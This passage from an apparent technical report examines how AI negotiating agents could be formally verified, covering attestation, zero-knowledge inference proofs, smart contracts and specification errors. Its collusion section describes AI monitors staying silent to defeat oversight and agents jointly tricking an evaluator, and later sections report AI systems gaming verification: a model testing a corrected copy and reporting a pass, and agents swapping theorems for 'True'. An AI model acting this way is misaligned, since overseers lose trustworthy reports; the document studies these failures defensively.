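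Later work has stayed with small models. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This is a useful test of an explanation, but a language model would require a far larger saving, because a vocabulary of 100,000 text pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 pieces.

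### "Never agrees to pay above 100"

Suppose that computing power were no problem and a verifier could handle any language model. The buyer's owner would still have to write the theorem. Its inputs and outputs are strings of text, so it might read:

for every conversation *s* and every reply *r* that the model can give to *s*, Agrees(*s*, *r*) ≤ 100,

where Agrees(*s*, *r*) is the price that the reply commits the buyer to, or 0 if there is none. Nobody has a formal definition of this function.

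A rule such as "the reply contains no number above 100" is easy to state, but it forbids some harmless replies and allows some agreements to pay more than 100. It forbids "120 is too much" but allows "95, plus 30 for shipping" and, in answer to a demand for 120, "Fine, it's a deal". A longer list of rules would handle these examples but miss others. The owner could instead define agreement as whatever a second language model labels as agreement, but that model's mistakes would then carry over to the theorem, and the seller could look for wording that causes them.

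"Means the same" has no formal definition for sentences, so researchers currently use a finite set of examples instead, as with the sentence classifier in the competition. They take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and use a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. It also doesn't apply to new rewordings outside the box, and a new rewording may fall there.

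The meaning of "can give" also matters, because a language model normally assigns every possible next piece of text a probability above 0. If the agent samples from these probabilities directly, every reply is possible, including "I accept 120", so the theorem is false for any model. The owner would have to exclude unlikely text when sampling, or prove an upper bound on the probability of a bad reply instead.

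Some properties of text can be defined without referring to its meaning. Secrecy, for example, can be stated as "For any two limits, the same messages from the seller lead to the same probabilities for every reply." The only obstacle to proving this is the size of the model. The owner can avoid that obstacle by giving the limit only to the gate, though the seller could still learn something from which purchases the gate blocks. Truthfulness is harder to prove because it requires a definition of what a message claims, which is missing, as well as a proof about the weights.

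The owner can require the model to state each price commitment as a number in a tool call. That way the owner doesn't have to define agreement, provided that nothing else the model writes is binding. But a gate can then check the number directly, so a proof about the model is no longer needed.

### What interpretability research can contribute

A compact proof for a language model would need an explanation of how the model works, and the outlook for complete explanations has worsened. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

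Translating a model's internal activity into text is one of the more promising research directions at Anthropic. The company already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a monitor might detect that a buyer is about to make up a rival offer, but it provides evidence about only one conversation at a time.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, finding explanations will be much easier, but a proof also needs a limit on how far each neuron's behavior can differ from its description. A description such as "this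 neuron responds to high prices" gives no such limit. The proof must also assume worst-case behavior from the neurons that nobody understands.

Interpretability might also help with the missing definition of agreement. If researchers found an internal signal that appears when a model commits to a price, a theorem could refer to that signal instead of the text. Researchers would still need experiments to test whether the signal accompanies every commitment, and a seller would have good reason to look for a conversation in which the model commits without it.

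## Showing a counterpart that the verified agent is the one running

Suppose the buyer's owner takes the payment out of the language model's hands and gives it to a short program *p*, which holds the agreed 80 and sends it to the seller once the goods arrive. The owner proves in Lean that *p* does this. For the seller, who ships first, the argument for relying on *p* has four premises:

- *p* has the property that the theorem states.
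- The seller can check the proof and understands the statement.
- The program that controls the money is *p*.
- Nobody can replace, override or stop *p* after the seller has checked.

A Lean proof can establish the first premise if the trusted base is sound. The last two concern a machine that belongs to the other side, so no theorem about *p* can establish them.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for computers that have to run programs from untrusted sources. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The sender supplies the program together with a proof. The receiver works out from the program what must be true for it to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

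If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver works out a different statement to check the proof against, and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The receiver therefore doesn't have to trust the sender.

The seller could check *p* in the same way, and should choose the property to be proved. Otherwise the buyer might prove something weaker, such as that *p* pays once the buyer confirms the arrival. The seller has to see *p* to check it, but *p* doesn't need to contain the buyer's price limit.

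However, Necula and Lee's receiver runs the program itself, so it knows which program is running. Here the buyer runs *p*, so the buyer can send the seller *p* with a valid proof and then run something else. Moving *p* to the seller's machine would only reverse the problem, because the seller would then control the buyer's money.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a machine is running a particular program. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. *πCreds* (2026) explains that the manufacturer embeds a signing key in the chip, and the chip signs the program's output together with a measurement of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. The seller can compile *p*, compute its fingerprint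 and compare it with the signed one.

The method also works for language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor attests to the software and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) attests to its own state. According to *πCreds*, the method barely slows many language-model workloads, because the overhead comes mostly from moving data between the two processors.

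The fingerprint covers the software at launch. If *p* can load new code later, or obeys new instructions from its owner, its behaviour can change while the fingerprint stays the same. The theorem therefore has to hold for everything *p* might receive after launch.

Someone also has to decide which fingerprints are acceptable. Anthropic says that in its own plans for running models in such environments, the server that manages the keys ultimately controls which fingerprints are accepted. The company is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run independent key servers. A seller would need that independence, because a buyer who controls the list of acceptable fingerprints can approve any program.

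The main weakness is that the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and extract secrets. An attacker who extracts the signing key this way can sign a statement that *p* is running when it isn't.

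A fix requires new hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead, so users also have to trust whoever guards the machine. If the server is in the buyer's own office, its attestation is weak evidence for a deal worth millions, though few buyers would physically attack it to save 80. If the buyer rents the server from a cloud company, the seller has to trust that company as well as the chip manufacturers.

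The seller also needs to know that the machine that signed the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. Otherwise the buyer could forward evidence from an honest machine. Protocols for this are still immature. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 12 registered vulnerabilities in attestation done early in a connection. A July version of the document (Sardar, 2026) gave the problem a severity of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 and 5.9 for two attacks on the hardware itself.

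Finally, the buyer can switch the machine off. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, explicitly excludes such denial of service from its guarantees, along with physical attacks. Attestation can support a safety property, such as "*p* never sends the money to anyone but the seller", but it can't ensure a liveness property, such as "*p* pays once the goods arrive", because the buyer can stop *p* before it pays.

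### Zero-knowledge proofs of execution

A cryptographic proof of execution can replace trust in the chip. It shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Unlike a Lean theorem, it covers only a single run. A zero-knowledge proof also hides selected information, such as a model's weights.

For a language model, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint, and the provider can't later pass off other weights as the ones behind it.
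2. It expresses the model's computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Matrix multiplication becomes a large set of sums, and functions that are hard to express this way become lookups in fixed tables.
3. It proves that all the equations hold. For the sums, it can use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about 2ⁿ terms to n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover who lies about the total is almost certain to fail one of them.

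In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews for a range of systems. Two recent systems are Sable, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way to check that a reply came from the model a provider claims to run. The table takes the figures for zkLLM and Attestable from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and the others from *Sable*. Security levels and input lengths differ, so the table shows orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

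| System | Model | Tokens per second | GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | A100 | under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | RTX PRO 6000 | 134.8 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | H100 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token) | 111 | H100 | 18.8 MB |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. If a buyer used Sable to prove each of 20 messages in a conversation of at most 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost at most $1.28 but could take half an hour on one GPU. That is affordable for a large purchase but too slow for a live negotiation, unless the buyer uses more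 GPUs or delivers the proofs afterwards.

A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random sampling and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if the model had ended it there. It does hide the model's weights, whereas about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditing models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's protocol also has a security proof in Lean, but its developers tested the programs that implement the protocol rather than proving them correct.

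A provable model has to differ slightly from the usual one, because ordinary floating-point results depend on details such as the order of additions. So Sable runs a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The loss on whole tasks is much smaller, at most 1.7 percentage points for two other models on two standard benchmarks.

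Even a free and instant proof would show the seller only that the buyer's messages came from a particular model. Nobody has proved how a model of that size behaves in a negotiation, so the seller would have to rely on other people's tests of the same model, which may have used a different prompt.

The buyer can't reveal its prompt if the prompt contains its price limit. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove facts about the hidden prompt and the amount of hidden reasoning without disclosing either. An auditor could then approve a prompt, and the seller could check that the buyer used it. So far, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about 450 seconds of GPU time.

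Proofs of execution take much less computation for a program as short as *p*, and each one would show that *p* made the decision. But they can't make the buyer carry the decision out, because a buyer who decides to keep the money can simply not send a proof.

### Contracts on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It can store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money. The computers all run the same contract and accept only the result its code prescribes. If *p* is such a contract, the seller can read its code and see that it already holds the 80. The buyer can't shut it down, because the other computers keep running it. The buyer also can't replace it unless the code includes a way to change the rules, so the seller should check for one before shipping.

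A blockchain thus supports the two premises that Lean can't establish, provided that honest computers hold most of the voting power. But the buyer has to lock up the money in advance, and the code and payments are normally public. Every computer repeats the work, so contracts have to be short and the language model has to run elsewhere. In *DAO-Agent* (2025), agents do the heavy computation outside the blockchain, and a contract checks the evidence and settles the rewards. A proof of 134.8 MiB would be far too large for a contract to check.

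The contract also can't detect whether the goods have arrived, so it relies on a report from an outside source, called an oracle. If the buyer is the oracle and the contract returns the money when the buyer denies receiving anything, a dishonest buyer can keep both the goods and the 80.

The contract could instead take 90 from the buyer and, only once the buyer confirms delivery, pay 80 to the seller and return 10. A buyer who has the goods then gains 20 by confirming and only 10 by refusing. But a buyer who receives a box of bricks loses 80 by confirming and 90 by refusing, so it confirms as well, and the seller has no reason to send the goods. Someone else therefore has to confirm delivery. A delivery company can report that a box arrived, though probably not that it contained the right item. The problem disappears if the contract can hold both sides of the trade and exchange both or neither,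 for example when both are digital assets on the same blockchain.

### The Lean-Verified Handshake

All of these methods work best for a short program, whereas most agents are too complicated for anyone to prove much about. One response is to leave the agents opaque and bind only their declared choices. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, proves in Lean what such an arrangement achieves in a Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone, for example with these payoffs:

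| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and defecting is safer for a player who knows nothing about the other. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting gives 2.5 on average and cooperating gives 2.

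Now suppose both agents have to act through a wrapper, a program to which each declares "cooperate" or "defect". A simple wrapper makes both cooperate if both declare "cooperate", and otherwise makes both defect. Each agent gets 4 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. Declaring "cooperate" is therefore never worse for an agent than declaring "defect", and is better if the other agent also declares "cooperate".

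Ondras proves a similar result for every game with the Stag Hunt's order of payoffs, for two or more players, whether or not their payoffs are the same. In these games, declaring "cooperate" weakly dominates declaring "defect", and mutual cooperation is the only Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium, as it does with the simple wrapper, because one agent can't change the outcome alone.

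The theorem assumes a trusted oracle, meaning a source of declarations that are always truthful. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which covers the same kind of theorem, describes the assumption as an external attestation that "faithfully reflects intent". In Lean, this is an explicit requirement called `TrustedOracle`. Ondras shows that the requirement isn't trivial by giving one example that meets it and another that fails it. The requirement is part of the theorem's statement, so it doesn't appear in Lean's list of axioms, and a reader who checks only that list will miss it.

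To meet this requirement, a real agent must satisfy the premises about which program is running and whether anyone can override it. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation might do this. The Lean proof therefore shows what follows if an agent has a binding wrapper, but not how to build one.

The simple wrapper would also work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where declaring "cooperate" would earn an agent 2 instead of 0 if the other agent did the same. But the binding would have to be much stronger. An agent that expects the other to cooperate in a Stag Hunt has no reason to evade the wrapper, while the buyer in the delivery problem would gain 80 by evading it.

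### When a change goes unnoticed

Duclaux and colleagues prove how much depends on the evidence each side has about the other. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of reading the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it could submit, every belief that program could receive, and every action available to the player, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent and would take that action given that belief.

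If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those without random choices between programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player swaps its program for a lookalike that defects, the opponent receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so the player who switched scores 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, which leaves only mutual defection.

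The theorem applies directly to a buyer who sends the seller a verified program but no evidence that it is the one running. The outcome is the same as with no proof, however good the proof is.

Evidence about one side isn't enough either if both act at the same time. Duclaux and colleagues show that a player whose deviations can't be detected always plays a best response to the other's action, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The other player then does better by defecting too. The payment program *p* avoids this problem because it acts after the seller. Once the goods have arrived, nobody has to predict what the seller will do, so only the buyer's side needs attestation or a contract.

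To study the ground between no information and full information, Duclaux and colleagues used the eight programs from their earlier analysis, including DupocBot, and varied two quantities:

- Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 to 1.
- Caution is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. It adds up the probabilities of all the opponents with which it would cooperate if it could identify them.

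Suppose DupocBot believes there is a 70% chance that its opponent is DupocBot and a 30% chance that it is DefectBot. With a caution of 0.8, it defects. With a caution of 0.6, it cooperates and can now be exploited, because it loses if the opponent is DefectBot.

At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection up to a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, and at a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. These thresholds apply when programs learn about how programs behave. When they instead learned how similar their opponent's code was to other code, the threshold at a caution of 0.5 fell to 0.07.

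The numbers 0.48 and 0.14 come from eight toy programs in one game with one set of payoffs, so they shouldn't be applied to real agents. They also depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the programs' budgets. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The general pattern is more plausible than the numbers, because a program that can tell cooperators from defectors can make defection unprofitable.

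### Language models that write programs for each other

Language models are good at judging what code does without a proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged about 88% of them correctly when the names of the strategies were hidden, and about 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. Still, a seller could exploit a model by searching for programs it misjudges, but couldn't do this with a correct proof.

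In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each round, they could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the others.

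Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which successful types of agent spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that only maximised their score displaced the rest.

This is weak evidence that readable code caused the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code mostly in the first round and later relied on the history of play. In a repeated game, simple reciprocity can sustain cooperation even if nobody can read the code. The experiment also guaranteed that each side saw the program that actually ran, and it involved no formal verification.

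*CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. The models scored 4.56 on average without any mechanism, 8.67 with contracts, 8.83 with a mediator, and 9.31 with repeated play alone. Language models thus seem able to use binding agreements when these are available. In a simulated game, the experimenters' software can enforce every agreement, but outside a simulation, someone has to provide the attestation or the contract.

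### Collusion

So far, both owners have wanted their agents to cooperate, but some safety methods rely on AI agents to criticise each other's answers or report each other's misbehaviour. If each agent earns a reward for reporting the other, and both do better when neither reports, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Oversight then fails at the 0.48 threshold for the people who rely on the reports. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of such methods should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

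A designer could, for instance, give neither agent evidence about the other's code and use different models for the two roles, since two copies of the same model already know a great deal about each other. That may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on this year's incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for the others, apparently against their individual interest. Duclaux and colleagues' theory of proof-based programs doesn't explain such behaviour, so withholding proofs may not prevent it.

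More openness could also help, as long as it extends to people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams can inspect the programs that agents submit, where they could find a clause that fixes prices as easily as one that pays on delivery. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this argument, because two agents could prove to each other that they will keep a bargain while hiding its terms from everyone else. Attestation can also make a threat credible, which matters in a commitment race.

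A designer can limit these risks by choosing who receives the evidence and how much it reveals. An auditor can check which model each of two monitoring agents is running without telling either agent the result. In the delivery problem, the seller needs evidence about only one short program, which can be public without revealing anything else about how the buyer's agent behaves.

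## Writing the proof, the specification and the model of the world

Attestation or a smart contract can show the seller which program controls the money. Someone still has to define "pays" and "arrive" formally, and then prove that this program pays once the goods arrive. If the guarantee is meant to cover the goods as well as the money, it also requires a model of the world outside the program, with facts such as how often sellers fail to ship. AI has made proofs far easier to produce and specifications quicker to write, though errors in specifications are still hard to spot. It has helped much less with models of the world.

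### Proofs

A language model can safely make many mistakes when it writes a proof, because the kernel rejects every failed attempt. Even so, for a long time automatic provers proved only a minority of the theorems that researchers gave them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) collects earlier results for Rocq and tests a new system, Aria. The table adds AutoRocq, from *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

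| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 from open-source projects | 32.0% |
| AutoRocq | 2026 | Lemmas extracted from test programs | 30.9% |
| Aria | 2026 | 4,257 from Iris | 100% |

AutoRocq builds a proof step by step. Its language model can search Rocq's libraries for useful lemmas before proposing a step, and it receives Rocq's error message when a step fails. In one example, it finished the proof in under three minutes even though 48 of its 59 attempted steps failed. It proved 48.0% of the mathematical lemmas and a smaller share of the lemmas about programs.

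Aria gives the model more freedom. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, receives the name of a lemma and writes a whole proof using any approach. The surrounding software checks each proof with Rocq's kernel and returns any error, for up to 30 attempts. It also prevents the agent from leaving a gap in the proof, assuming the goal as an axiom or changing the lemma.

Aria proved everything it tried, without expert help on the proofs. This included the 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, and 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas of the reglang library, of which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight, and 72 lemmas missing from an unfinished Lean version of Iris.

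However, these lemmas were known to be provable, and experts had already written the definitions and broken the theory into lemmas. Iris is also public, so the model may have seen the experts' proofs in training. The Lean proofs are better evidence because no Lean versions existed before, although the Rocq originals did. Kan and colleagues didn't test Aria on AutoRocq's lemmas, so the increase from 30.9% to 100% doesn't measure progress on any one task.

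*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed parallel agents that moved the verified core of the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original modules have 149,038 lines, and the agents proved all 4,908 theorems on their list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction. But the agents had a finished design and finished proofs to follow, which CompCert's original developers did not have.

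The agents could also change the compiler and keep it proved correct. In 24 hours of work on the Lean version, GPT-6 Astra cut the running time of 29 small compiled programs by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and it repaired the correctness proof to match. Such repairs are useful for anyone whose agent changes often, since without them the theorem would no longer apply to the current code.

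There is now similar evidence for software that was not designed with proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and look for crashes. The project turned these tests into theorems that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and work on them exposed hundreds of bugs.

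Long proofs are no longer much of an obstacle in mathematics either. Mathematicians had expected formalising Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years. According to SiliconANGLE, an internal Anthropic model did it in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way.

The years of expert labour behind seL4 are a poor guide to how much work a proof takes today. For a short payment program or an action gate, the proof should now be one of the easier parts. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, found that GPT-5.4 could solve 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks within 50 calls to the model. Each task supplied a specification and required a program with a proof. Easier proof-writing helps little with theorems about a language model's weights, because the difficulty there is the size of the calculation. A supporter of formal methods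 calls that whole line of work a "nonstarter" in the essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*.

Specifications were also easier to produce for the 123 libraries than they would be for a bargaining agent. A tool could derive them from existing tests because "never crashes" means much the same thing for every library, whereas the meaning of "never overpays" depends on what the agent's owner wants.

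### Two wrong versions of "never overpays"

Suppose the seller charges fees on top of its price. A deal then consists of a price and fees, and the buying agent either accepts it or refuses. The owner, whose limit is still 100, asks for an agent that never overpays, and an AI system might formalise this in either of two ways:

```lean
structure Deal where
  price : Nat
  fees  : Nat

def FirstVersion (accepts : Deal → Bool) : Prop :=
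  ∀ d : Deal, accepts d = true → d.price + d.fees ≤ 100

def SecondVersion (accepts : Deal → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : Deal, accepts d = true ↔ d.price ≤ 100
```

The first version lets the agent accept a deal only if the total is at most 100. An agent that refuses everything satisfies it, and the proof is one line long:

```lean
example : FirstVersion (fun _ => false) := by
  intro d h; simp at h
```

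The second version replaces "only if" with "exactly when", which forces the agent to trade whenever the condition holds. But it leaves out the fees, so an agent that follows it will accept a price of 95 with fees of 30 and pay 125.

| Agent | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | satisfied | violated |
| Accepts if the price is at most 100 | violated | satisfied |
| Accepts if price plus fees is at most 100 | satisfied | violated |

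The owner wants the agent in the last row, but it fails the second version because it refuses the deal at 95 plus 30. An AI system required to complete the proof would therefore change this correct agent into one that overpays.

Putting the total into the second version fixes both faults. Even then, the theorem covers only the fees listed in the deal. If the seller adds a handling charge after the agent accepts, the owner pays more than 100 and the theorem is still true.

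*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, an essay from 2026, warns that such mistakes are common in formal work and that AI makes some of them more likely. A definition can accidentally make the theorem trivial or useless. For instance, a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves what programs do is worth little if it rests on an unstated assumption that every program finishes. An AI system may also prove something about a simplified copy of the program. In one example from the essay, an early version of Google's Gemini had to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program while copying it, ran the test on the corrected copy and reported a pass.

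A much larger failure of this kind nearly occurred in the CompCert port. While translating the definitions, the agents replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which Lean can prove in one step. The translated code still compiled, and the kernel would have accepted proofs of these statements even though they showed nothing about CompCert. Other agents found the problem when they compared the translation with the Rocq source, before the main work on proofs began.

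A specification can also be correct but cover too little. lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data (Lorica, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, 2026). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a stress test of 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in the code that reads ZIP headers, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file whose contents have a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash (kirancodes.me, *who watches the watchers*). The buying agent's equivalent of the header-reading code is the code that reads the seller's message.

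### How often specifications are wrong

Measured error rates vary widely with the task. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared AI-written specifications for 110 Dafny programs with experts' versions and found 106 logically equivalent. The error rate was therefore at most 3.6%, close to the 2.47% for the workflow conditions in *Lean4Agent*.

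Those programs were mostly right, but an owner wants verification because the program may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. A model received each program and its contest problem, without being told that the program was faulty, and wrote a specification. A good specification should make verification of the faulty program fail.

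| Model | Specification judged correct | Faulty program passes verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 7.6% |

The last column matters most, because it counts cases in which an owner would receive a broken program along with a proof. It includes only the passes that the researchers could classify. In more than half of these, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and in the rest the specification was too weak to expose the mistake.

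The low share of correct specifications overstates the problem. Many specifications failed the syntax check, which does no harm, and the automatic classifier couldn't judge 303 of those from GPT-5.5. The models also ran without their reasoning mode. Newer models that reason before answering would probably do better, but the incentive to copy the code would remain. On 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification more often when it saw only the code (36.6%) than when it also saw the problem (25.2%). A specification that mirrors the program is easy to prove, but if the program is faulty, the specification repeats the fault.

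People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean programming tasks with human-written specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The agents' own specifications were valid for 87.0% to 98.8% of the tasks, depending on the model. The comparison favours the agents, because they largely judged validity themselves and an agent got credit for a task if at least one of its runs succeeded. Still, it would be hard to argue from these results that an owner is safer writing the formal statement by hand.

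### Catching a bad specification

The easiest remedy is to test the specification on examples before proving anything. The owner of the buying agent could list a few deals with the right answers, such as accepting 80 with no fees and refusing 95 with fees of 30. The first example exposes the version that lets the agent refuse everything, and the second exposes the version that leaves out fees. *SpecRL* (2026) applies this idea by scoring a specification on the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. In the study of 110 Dafny programs, tests of this kind caught postconditions from Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak, even though the program had passed verification.

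Examples cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. *MutDafny* (2025) looks for others by introducing errors into the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If the agent's `≤ 100` becomes `≤ 200` and the theorem can still be proved, the theorem was too weak. In a proof assistant, one can also prove that a bad program violates the specification. The theorem "an agent that refuses everything does not satisfy this" takes a line or two, and it's false for the first version of the specification above.

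A similar check finds assumptions that can never hold. A theorem that starts with "for every deal with a price below 0" is true whatever it concludes, because no such deal exists. *KaPilot* (2026) detects this by adding a conclusion that is always false. If the verifier still reports success, the assumptions can never hold, so the specification guarantees nothing.

Another option is to have two AI systems formalise the same request separately and prove the results equivalent, but this method has limits. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks in CLEVER where the English description allowed more than one sensible reading, so two correct specifications could disagree. Two specifications that nothing can satisfy also count as equivalent. And comparing specifications can't settle whether "at most 100" includes sales tax if the owner's request leaves that open.

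That leaves review by people. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) writes, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Most owners can't read Lean, so they need help. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one model translate the formal statement back into English and a second compare the translation with the original request. The first model doesn't see the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards finding sorting in the specification. For the first version above, the translation would read something like "if the agent accepts a deal, the total is at most 100", and an attentive owner might notice that nothing obliges the agent to accept.

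All of the faulty Dafny contracts in the benchmark passed verification, and claimcheck caught 94.5% of them. It caught 88.4% of the faulty Lean statements. Its main advantage over simply asking a model whether the request and specification agree was fewer false alarms, and Amster and colleagues found that this advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge they tried. Most of the faults were small artificial edits, such as a changed number or a negated statement. A requirement that nobody wrote down, like the handling charge, would be missing from both the request and the specification, so comparing them would not reveal it.

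In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the evidence above also suggests it. The amount a person has to read is still manageable. For Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean, it is mainly ten definitions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

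Even a perfect specification of the buying agent's decisions doesn't establish that the goods will arrive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and "base level reality", and considers each gap between them substantially difficult. Proofs and review deal with the earlier gaps, but dealing with the gap between the implementation and reality requires a model of the world.

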